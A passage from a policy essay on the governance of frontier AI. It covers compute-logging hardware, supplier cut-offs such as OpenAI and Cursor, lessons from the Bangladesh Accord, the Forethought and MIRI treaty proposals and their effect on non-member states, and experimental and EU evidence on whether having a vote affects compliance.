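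Proposals for "hardware-enabled guarantees" come closest to making chip access depend on verified safety practice. A secure processor attached to the AI chip would log large training runs and sign the log so that any tampering could be detected. An outside body could compare the log with the developer's declarations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests capping the computing power available for work that lacks such a record. A coalition of states could also use the records to decide which countries received chips.

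The records could show that a developer trained a larger model than it had declared, but they would be much weaker evidence that its engineers had looked hard for dangerous abilities or acted on what they found. The paper also acknowledges that older chips lack the hardware and that monitoring raises concerns about civil liberties. Smuggling would weaken the scheme too. The paper cites a network that, according to the US Justice Department, smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

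### OpenAI's threat to leave Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, an AI coding tool, shows that a supplier can cut off a customer without alleging that the customer has broken its rules. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra.

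OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It points out that Twitter broke a contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It also cites a new level of responsibility for how customers used Astra.

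Those reasons are plausible, but OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because its own coding tool, Codex, competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive weapon. The safety argument also had a gap, because developers could have gone on using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, and the models' answers would still have passed through software that SpaceX owned.

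Cursor could have survived losing access to OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said they handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, though Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. A start-up that relied on OpenAI for all its traffic would have had about eleven weeks to rebuild its product.

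OpenAI didn't carry out the threat. It extended access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that included Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI said the deal put stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs. The companies haven't published those protections. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public. OpenAI may have got the safeguards it wanted, or decided that the customer was worth keeping.

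Anthropic made a similar decision in June 2025 for a more openly commercial reason. It sharply reduced Claude access for another coding tool, Windsurf, with less than five days' notice, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

### Telling a safety term from a commercial one

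Little in the law would stop a supplier from presenting a commercial cut-off as a safety measure. American companies are generally free to choose their customers. European law restricts refusals by dominant companies, but a tool that gets 95% of its traffic from other sources would struggle to show that it couldn't do without OpenAI. The EU's rules on switching cloud providers don't help either. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they protect customers that want to leave a supplier, not those the supplier wants to drop.

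One test of a supplier's term is whether it covers the danger the supplier uses to justify it. OpenAI's new policy bans customers from using its models' outputs to train "alternatives to or substitutes for" those models. OpenAI's stated reason is that training on outputs can pass on capabilities without the safeguards. That risk is real, but the ban depends on whether the new model competes with OpenAI's. A competitor with excellent safeguards needs OpenAI's permission, while a company training a poorly protected model for a purpose OpenAI doesn't serve could fall outside the ban.

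The same policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI has good reason not to want strangers attacking its systems, and it allows customers to evaluate and benchmark its models. But the rule also gives the company some control over who may look for failures in its systems.

Customers would be better protected if suppliers had to apply the same terms to their own products and allow independent review of decisions to cut customers off. It would also help if customers could leave. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) argues that people who use frontier AI have "no exit and no voice", partly because they can't take the history they have built up with one system to another. Stanger wants companies to make that history portable. Her argument fits individual users and small firms much better than it fits Cursor, which could leave because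 it already offered several suppliers' models.

### Factory audits and the Bangladesh Accord

For decades, clothing brands have imposed safety rules on companies that depend on them. Most wrote a code of conduct and sent auditors to check the factories, which had no vote on the code.

In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, Locke, Qin and Brause (2007) examined Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and found that conditions at almost 80% of the suppliers had stayed the same or got worse. Audits can also miss the main danger. In September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi that had received a certificate for good working conditions weeks before.

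Who pays the auditor affects what the auditor reports. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid them. This was a correlation, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned some industrial plants to a new system in which auditors were paid from a central fund, could not choose their clients and faced random rechecks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The White House Accord allows an AI developer to choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in both studies.

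In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Two groups of brands responded by setting up safety programmes with different designs. Around 200 companies, many of them European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with trade unions, covering about 1,600 factories. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, which had a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The Accord published its inspection reports, and brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. Brands also had to agree prices that let factories afford the repairs.

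The brands themselves accepted binding arbitration. In 2016 the unions brought claims against two of them for failing to get their suppliers to make repairs on time. One brand settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. A factory worker couldn't have brought such a claim under an ordinary code of conduct, because the brand would have made no promise to the worker.

Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which covered more than 600 factories and did not give unions an equal share of control. By late 2018 the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of the repairs, while the Accord reported that nearly 90% of the problems found in its first inspections had been fixed. Each programme reported its own figure for a different group of factories, though many factories supplied brands in both. The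 figures don't show that arbitration or union seats led to more repairs.

Both programmes seem to have been much more effective than most ordinary audits, probably because many buyers threatened to leave the same factory at once. Boudreau (2024) tested part of this in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, an experiment with 84 Bangladeshi factories in which Alliance buyers began enforcing a law on workplace safety committees earlier at some factories than at others. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, with no sign of lower wages or employment. Company-run enforcement can therefore work, at least while the companies want it to. The main advantage of the Accord's design was that unions could act if a brand lost interest.

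Factory owners paid for much of the work, and the brands' promise on prices gave them limited protection. Mark Anner, a labour researcher, found that the price of Bangladeshi trousers exported to the United States fell by 13% in the five years after Rana Plaza. The owners also had no seats on the Accord's committee, and both they and the Bangladeshi government objected to a foreign body policing the industry. In 2020, after a long court dispute, the Accord handed its work in Bangladesh to a new council in which factory owners, brands and unions have equal numbers of seats.

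An AI supplier that copied the Accord would have to accept limits on its own power. OpenAI, for example, would let an arbitrator decide whether a customer had broken a safety term, and people affected by its customers' products would help run the scheme. OpenAI would still need the right to suspend access immediately in an emergency, and the arbitrator would rule afterwards.

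## Proposed AI treaties and the states outside them

Some proposed AI treaties would restrict countries that haven't signed them, whereas a company that builds on a supplier's model at least signs a contract. International law limits how much these treaties can restrict those countries.

### What a treaty can do to an outsider

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state, meaning one outside the treaty, without its consent. For an obligation, Article 35 also requires that the treaty's members intend to create it and that the third state expressly accept it in writing. A rule can also bind outsiders as customary law once states in general follow it and believe the law obliges them to, but a new limit on AI training would have no such history.

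Suppose the United States and China agreed that no country could train a model above a certain size. Brazil would have no duty to obey. The two countries could still refuse to sell it chips until it complied, because withholding a benefit doesn't create an obligation. Members of the ozone treaty similarly refused to trade in CFCs with countries outside it. But the United States and China would have to keep their own promises to Brazil. All three belong to the WTO, whose members normally may not discriminate against one another's goods, so the United States and China would probably have to invoke its national security exception.

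### Laws made by the Security Council

States can also consent in advance to rules they haven't seen. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, every UN member agrees to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, which has fifteen members. Five (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) are permanent and have a veto, and the other ten serve two-year terms. A binding decision needs nine votes and no veto. The 178 UN members outside the Council at any time are bound by its decisions but have no vote on them.

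The Council has mostly used this power against particular governments. But 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that had not taken effect because too few countries had ratified it. A country that had decided against the treaty therefore had to follow much of it. In 2004 Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Pakistan, then an elected member, objected that fifteen states should not legislate for the world, but it voted in favour. India, which was not on the Council, said it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its own parliament.

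A UN Security Council resolution could require every country to license large training runs, once the Council had found that AI threatened international peace. No treaty could bind so many states so quickly. However, the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, could each veto any version they disliked. The Council could still impose the rule on countries without a veto, such as Brazil or Norway, against their will.

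### Forethought's division of the votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a multinational project with a monopoly on building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought, a British research organisation, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI.

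The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Votes would be proportional to equity, as they were in Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments set up in 1964. The United States would get 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which agree not to build frontier models themselves. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, although companies would get no votes.

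Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could pass or block them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could block these alone too, as could any four founders together.

Countries outside the founding group could not block a major decision on their own. If all of them voted against it, they would have 33% of the votes, just short of the third they would need, and the founders could pass it with their 67%. One founder voting with them would normally be enough to change the result.

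This assumes that all the equity carries votes. If some of it doesn't, and the project counts only voting shares, American influence grows:

| Equity that votes | Total voting equity | US share of votes | Extra equity the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10 for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23 for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
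| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The last two rows could describe the project's early years, because it would sell the 23% in stages. They could also describe a later period if companies bought the whole 23%. In both cases the United States would have two-thirds of the votes, and only the requirement that six founders agree would stop it from making major decisions alone. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves that requirement out.

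The founders would have some physical protection as well. Each would have a switch that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allowed, the founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of them would have to agree to unlock the model. Countries that bought shares later would get neither safeguard.

Intelsat's history offers those countries some hope. The United States began with a majority of the votes, but the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40%. Forethought's proposed treaty would also be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But if AGI came first, the other countries would be asking for more votes when the American-led project already controlled the most valuable technology in the world.

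### The price of good standing

A country that stayed out of the project but wanted to be in good standing would give up two things:

- It could not train a model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's permission, and the project would have to be able to verify this. The limit is ten times New York's threshold for a frontier model.
- It could not launch cyberattacks or take other aggressive action against members.

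In return it would receive:

- a share of the project's profits;
- cheap but restricted access to the project's models;
- the right to trade in AI products and in goods that AI helps to develop;
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty;
- a promise of a fair share of any resources that AI makes newly valuable.

Only members could buy frontier chips. A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

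Kenya is unlikely to train a model of this size soon, so the terms would restrict it little at first. They could become stricter if the project lowered the computing threshold. Changing the threshold isn't on Forethought's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently lower it alone. Whether a country is in good standing is on the list, but Kenya would have no right to be heard on either question. The arrangement resembles adherence to an export-control group, but with a far larger penalty for noncompliance.

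It is unclear whether Kenya's equity would carry votes. Forethought says that votes follow equity and that only countries can vote, which suggests that it would. But the appendix lists influence over decisions as something members receive in addition to the benefits of good standing, and board seats go to countries that have made more than 1% of the investment. It therefore seems more likely that Kenya's equity would not carry votes. The answer would hardly matter to Kenya because its share would be so small. Half of the reserved equity goes equally to each country and half goes by population, so Kenya would have about 0.07% of the total if every UN member outside the founding group were in good standing.

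Forethought concedes that its founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that this may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI. That argument is persuasive if the alternative is an American government project with no foreign votes. The case for the project is much weaker if the alternative is several regulated companies in different countries, because Kenya would be giving up a choice of suppliers and accepting a monopoly.

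Forethought describes the proposal as closer to work in progress than its usual publications and expects many of the details to be wrong. It does not plan to pursue this line of research for now.

### A treaty that two countries control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence rather than pursue superintelligence jointly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team and defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

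The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Both limits are far below the amount used to train current frontier models. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum.

An Executive Council would run the treaty and act only by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could later add others. A technical body would propose changes to the limits, and its head could make urgent changes, which would need the Council's approval to last beyond 30 days.

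Only the Council could amend the treaty. Other members could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them. These members could also attend a review conference every three years, and the Council could invite selected members to join its discussions. Most countries that signed would therefore be bound by rules they could not change, too. If 191 states joined, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 189 would have no vote.

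Requiring consensus also makes it hard to enforce the treaty against its two leaders. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site would need the Council's approval, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each country's intelligence services to monitor the other, with full access to the technical body's information. That might reassure the two governments, but it would do less for the other members, which would depend on them to reveal what they found.

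Under the treaty described in MIRI's *Summary*, a technical body would have to approve sales and transfers of advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them, and members would deny both to non-members. MIRI also recommends banning imports of AI services from non-members and restricting their supplies of raw materials for the AI industry. Members would have to stop their own citizens and companies from helping with prohibited research anywhere.

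MIRI's proposed treaty would set a low limit on unmonitored hardware in member countries. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

### Sanctions, sabotage and airstrikes

If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the draft treaty would let any member take "protective actions" against it, whether or not that country had joined. Members would normally start with sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or immediately in an emergency, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres.

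A member would need credible evidence before attacking, and the attack would have to be a necessary and proportionate response. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack only afterwards.

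The draft defines an attempt to build superintelligence very broadly, as any AI development that exceeds the limits without permission. Read literally, that would include a country training another model like R1. Airstrikes over such a model would be hard to defend as proportionate, but the country launching them would be the first to judge whether they were.

Non-members could reasonably reply that none of this binds them. Under Article 34, a treaty between the United States and China can't take away Brazil's right not to be attacked. The draft relies partly on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a country may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but far fewer would accept a strike on a research project that might become dangerous later. The Security Council could authorise force, but Russia,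 Britain and France could each veto it.

A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Even after leaving, it would face protective actions if it seemed to be building superintelligence. MIRI argues that without these conditions, members with many chips would be the most dangerous countries to let go. A government could use the treaty's benefits to build up its AI industry, leave, and start a training run before anyone could respond.

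This greatly reduces the value of the right to leave. A country that joined with a thousand chips would leave with almost none, worse off than when it signed. A government that foresaw this might never join, although it would then have trouble replacing its chips as they wore out.

Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and came under Security Council sanctions five days later. But those sanctions bound North Korea because it belonged to the UN, not because of the treaty it had left. They are better evidence for acting through the Security Council than for letting individual members decide to use force.

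### Why MIRI would bind countries that refuse

MIRI argues that one superintelligence, built anywhere with present methods, would probably kill everyone. If so, a treaty that covers only cautious countries might make things worse, because they would slow down while reckless ones carried on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

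Outsiders could also weaken the treaty without building superintelligence themselves. MIRI worries that researchers would move to countries with no limits, that members would secretly move projects there, and that companies free of safety costs would undercut competitors inside the treaty.

Research is a particular problem because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations could produce what takes 10²⁴ today. A project just below the reporting threshold could then match one that the treaty bans.

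The strength of the argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction should justify a halt, and they cite surveys and statements in which many experts give estimates around that level. Those estimates are judgements about a technology nobody has built. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could accept limits on chip sales but would have little reason to accept airstrikes.

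The sovereignty objection is that the treaty would let the United States and China decide which technology every other country may have. They have done more than anyone else to create the danger, yet they would write the rules and could block inspections of themselves. A country in the treaty could lose useful medical or scientific models because American and Chinese inspectors refused to approve them. A country outside the treaty could lose access to the chips it needed to run existing models.

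Another concern is mistaken intelligence. In 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq, largely because of intelligence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Evidence about a secret training run could be just as misleading, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or running a shopping website.

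MIRI can answer that sovereignty also protects Americans and Chinese, who would have no vote on a Brazilian project that might kill them, just as Brazilians would have no vote on the treaty. This is a good reason to cover every country, but not to give only two of them a vote. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because fewer members can change the rules faster and no agreement could work without the United States and China. They also leave room for more members. A Council with ten seats would be slower, but it could impose the same limits.

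Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, which perhaps gives it more leverage than any other territory. Yet it would have little or no influence over the rules under either of two proposed plans. Forethought would leave it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, though Taiwan could still buy shares. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear materials.

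### The September 2026 call

Some countries without a leading frontier developer have asked for a larger role. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched it on 21 September. The other signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

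They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding and doesn't specify those levels. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, so the countries that did were mostly asking for a say over companies based elsewhere.

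Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers that model but wants to keep other options open in case people reject the idea simply because it would operate under the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

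The IAEA would be a much more inclusive model than MIRI's Council. Its board has 35 members. The outgoing board chooses 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and all the member states elect the other 22. An AI agency with the same design would give the United States and China lasting seats, and Kenya could expect one from time to time. IAEA inspectors work under agreements with each country, so an agency like it would fit the rule on consent but could do little about a country that refused to sign.

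### What middle powers could demand

Countries with large economies but no leading frontier developer, often called middle powers, could write safety rules together and close their markets to developers that broke the rules. These rules would bind American and Chinese developers and shape the models used in some smaller countries, but neither the developers nor those countries would have a say in them. A developer that would rather leave Canada than follow a costly rule might follow it if ten countries imposed it together.

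Forethought lists threats that other democracies could use to get the United States to share control of AGI, including closing markets, withholding chips and chip-making equipment, barring their citizens from working on American projects, and starting an AGI project of their own. It admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today but thinks that could change if governments believed AGI was close.

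The United States could retaliate with tariffs, and Barrett and Dannenberg's model suggests that retaliation makes a group of this kind less likely to hold together. Using economic leverage also hurts the country that has it. ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, is Dutch. According to The National, a new measure to curb China's access to chips was already drawing opposition in the Netherlands. Dutch voters might be even less willing to restrict sales to American customers.

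The network of government AI safety institutes, which ten founding members launched in November 2024, demands much less of countries than a treaty would. Policy researchers have suggested tiers of membership. Governments with institutes that can test frontier models would be full members and agree on shared methods, while others would join as associates or observers. That would keep technical decisions with people who can do the tests, but it would also favour countries rich enough to pay for them. The network's methods are voluntary, but if the EU made one of the network's tests a condition for selling a model, companies from an observer country would have to pass a test their government had no vote on.

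### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on AI rules in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September 2026 that he would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that his model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups wrote principles for each country to put into practice.

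Burnham hopes to have a "compact" ready for the leaders' summit in November 2027. His proposed principles cover control, transparency, independent verification of AI development and making the most of its benefits, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that few people know what form the compact would take and that it would need American and Chinese approval. One official described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". If Britain went ahead with only the countries that agreed, the rules might be stricter but might not cover most frontier developers.

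Before Burnham announced his plan, G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines that the United States proposed. The principles favour separate rules for each industry and advise against creating new bodies to regulate AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. G20 leaders were due to consider formally adopting them at their summit in Florida in December 2026. Burnham will therefore have to persuade some of the same governments either to accept independent verification without a new regulator or to change their minds about creating one.

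A G20 compact would also leave many countries out of the drafting. The G20 has 19 member countries plus the EU and the African Union. Nearly a hundred UN members neither belong to the G20 nor are represented through those two bodies. Norway is one of them, although Støre hopes that the G20 will take up the call he launched.

Countries outside an AI treaty might still feel strong pressure to follow its rules. After the financial crisis, many countries outside the Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, adopted its new rules because investors and foreign regulators expected it. The G20's Financial Stability Board later set up regional groups to consult about 70 outside governments. Britain could consult Norway on AI in the same way, which would let Norway help shape decisions but, as in the EEA, not vote on them.

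## Whether people and states comply less with rules they had no say in

The earlier condition for compliance, p(F + L) ≥ c, does not depend on whether a developer voted on the rule. If people obey a rule partly because they helped choose it, a rule-maker that excludes developers needs more inspectors or larger fines to get the same compliance. Researchers have looked for this effect among students, states and companies, but not yet among frontier developers.

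### Why a high compliance rate can mislead

In the early 1990s some scholars noticed that governments keep most of their treaties without much threat of punishment, and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued instead that governments comply because they mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They call the change a treaty requires its "depth", and argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. The UN climate convention described earlier fits their argument well.

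Compliance rates can also be high because those unwilling to comply never joined. Suppose four of ten developers would follow any sensible safety rule, and the other six would follow one only under threat of a penalty. If only the four join a voluntary code and all of them follow it, compliance is 100%. If a law that none of the ten voted on covers them all, and three of the six comply to avoid fines, compliance is 70%. The code has the higher rate, but seven developers run safety tests under the law and only four do under the code.

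A study's findings also depend on what it counts as compliance. A parliament can copy a European directive into national law without anyone inspecting a factory, and a developer can publish a safety framework without running the tests in it. Most research on states counts formal steps like these because they are on the public record.

### Votes in the laboratory

In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) tested whether voting itself changes behaviour. They had 276 students at Brown University play a game in anonymous groups of four, with a random partner from the group in each round. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the other with 10, so players earned more by defecting whatever their partner did. Over the first ten rounds, the students cooperated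 only 18% of the time.

They then voted on whether to fine lone defectors, which would cut their 60 points to 48. The computer followed the vote in some groups. In others, which it picked at random, it ignored the vote and decided at random whether to introduce the fine. The students learned whether the computer had followed their vote, then played ten more rounds.

The random override deals with a problem in most earlier research. A group that votes for a fine probably contains more people who like to cooperate, so it would cooperate more even if voting had no effect on anyone. Dal Bó and colleagues could instead compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether the group or the computer had introduced it. These are the shares who cooperated in the first round under the fine:

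| The student's own vote | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% of 55 students | 58% of 33 students |
| Against the fine | 41% of 17 students | 42% of 31 students |

The fine raised cooperation by an estimated 50 percentage points when the group chose it and by 36 when the computer imposed it, after adjusting for how students had voted. Letting the vote decide therefore added about 14 points. Among students who had supported the fine, this difference lasted through all ten rounds.

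Students who had voted against the fine behaved the same at first whether their group had outvoted them or the computer had overruled everyone. They cooperated more for a few rounds in the groups that had chosen the fine, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners, but this faded. A developer that loses a vote on an expensive safety rule is in much the same position as these students, so giving it the vote might do little for its compliance. (With only 17 students in one cell, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.)

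The selection problem hardly affects this result, since no student could leave the game to avoid the fine. Its weakness is that the game was very unlike regulation. The students earned about $25 each, and the software fined every lone defector automatically, whereas a regulator may never notice a skipped safety test. Each player's best choice also depended heavily on what the others did. Even with the fine, cooperating was the better choice only if a player thought the partner was at least 94% likely to cooperate.

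Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, also explain their results by people's expectations about one another. Their participants could contribute to a common pot or keep their money and still benefit from everyone else's contributions. When the experimenters imposed a fine too small to deter anyone, it failed to secure contributions, but compliance was much better when the participants had chosen the fine themselves. Voting for the fine led people to expect that others would contribute, and people who expected this tended to contribute too. In an earlier version of the paper, Tyran and Feld reported that severe fines stopped free-riding almost completely.

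If the same is true of companies, having a say matters most where penalties are weak. A big developer that expected to lose the New York market if it cheated would probably comply even without a vote. But Tyran and Feld's comparison is less reliable than the one at Brown, because groups that choose a mild fine may already be more cooperative.

Later work narrows the finding further. *The Democracy Effect*, by Dal Bó, Foster and Kenju Kamei, applies a new statistical method to the Brown data and finds the effect again. This checks the original analysis but doesn't replicate the result with new people. The paper also reports that voting had no detectable effect in an experiment where participants did a real task and nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort.

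Filing an incident report costs a frontier developer about the same whatever its competitors do, so a vote on the reporting deadline might have very little effect on whether it complies. Delaying a powerful model costs far more if competitors carry on, so each developer needs to believe the others will wait. A joint vote might help convince them, but so could a law with credible inspections.

### EU law in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

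The EEA comes close to a natural comparison, because thirty countries apply many of the same directives and three of them had no vote on any. A directive sets a goal and a deadline, and each country then has to write it into national law. The European Commission's Single Market Scoreboard counts the directives that each country has failed to write into its law on time:

| | EU members | Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway |
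|---|---|---|
| Overdue, December 2024 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Overdue, December 2025 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Average delay, December 2024 | 11.9 months | 14 months |
| Average delay, December 2025 | 9.7 months | 22 months |

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which have no vote on EU directives, went in a single year from having a larger share of overdue directives than the EU average to having a slightly smaller one. The latest gap is about one directive per country. Iceland's share was above the EU average at 1.5%, while Norway's and Liechtenstein's were below it at 0.7% each. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Internal Market Scoreboard* (2026) reports an average of 0.9% for the three countries on 31 May 2026 but gives no EU figure for that date.

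The longer delays look worse than they are. Norway's average rose to 34.9 months in December 2025, but it covered only six overdue directives. According to the EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Binnenmarktanzeiger* (2026), one of them was more than seven years late, which alone adds at least 14 months to the average. By May, the average had fallen to 23.4 months.

A more serious problem is that the scoreboard covers only laws the three countries have already accepted. In December 2025 it counted 819 directives for them and 1,022 for the EU. Part of the difference has nothing to do with reluctance, since some directives fall outside the EEA Agreement and the EU repeals others before the Joint Committee deals with them. But a law that Norway dislikes can stay in the backlog described earlier for years, and during that time Norway can't be late in applying it. In April 2026 the backlog was equal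 to about a tenth of the 5,944 directives and regulations that the scoreboard covers.

This is a mild form of the selection problem. The three countries keep the rules they have taken on about as well as EU members do, but they have more control over when they take them on. A fair comparison would also count the delay before a law enters the Agreement, and the countries without a vote are clearly slower by that measure. Part of that delay comes from a second adoption procedure that EU members don't have to go through, so lack of a vote isn't the only reason for it.

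The scoreboard also measures only whether countries enact laws on time. There is less evidence about how they apply them. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 228 cases open at the end of the year, involving complaints, national laws that may not match the directive, and rules that a country may have applied wrongly. More than half concerned Norway, which does well on the scoreboard. Complaints had more than doubled in a year, to 66, which could mean that officials were applying the rules less carefully or that more people had learned how to complain.

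### Countries that adopted EU law before they could vote

Countries that want to join the EU must first adopt its existing law, including thousands of acts they had no vote on. The ten that joined in 2004 had particular reason to fall behind in complying with EU law afterwards, because most were poor and had weak civil services, and the EU could no longer threaten to keep them out.

In *Compliance after Conditionality*, Sedelmeier (2016) counted the formal steps the European Commission took against each country from 2005 to 2010 for breaking EU law. Nearly all the new members did better than nearly all the old ones. Poland and the Czech Republic lagged behind the other new members but still did better than the average old member.

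He gives two reasons. These countries had set up specialised offices to put the large volume of EU law into effect before they joined, and many kept those offices. Their governments had also learned from years of inspection reports to connect compliance with being a good member. The candidates resented how the EU had dictated terms to them, but this doesn't seem to have made them comply less.

Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), in *Larger and more law abiding*, looked further back, using formal warnings that the Commission sent to governments between 1978 and 2015. New members had not voted on the EU law they inherited, yet they complied better than existing members after three of the four expansions. The exception was Greece, Spain and Portugal, which joined in the 1980s and at one point had more than twice as many infringements as the old members. France and Italy, which had helped write EU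 law from the start, were among the members that complied least.

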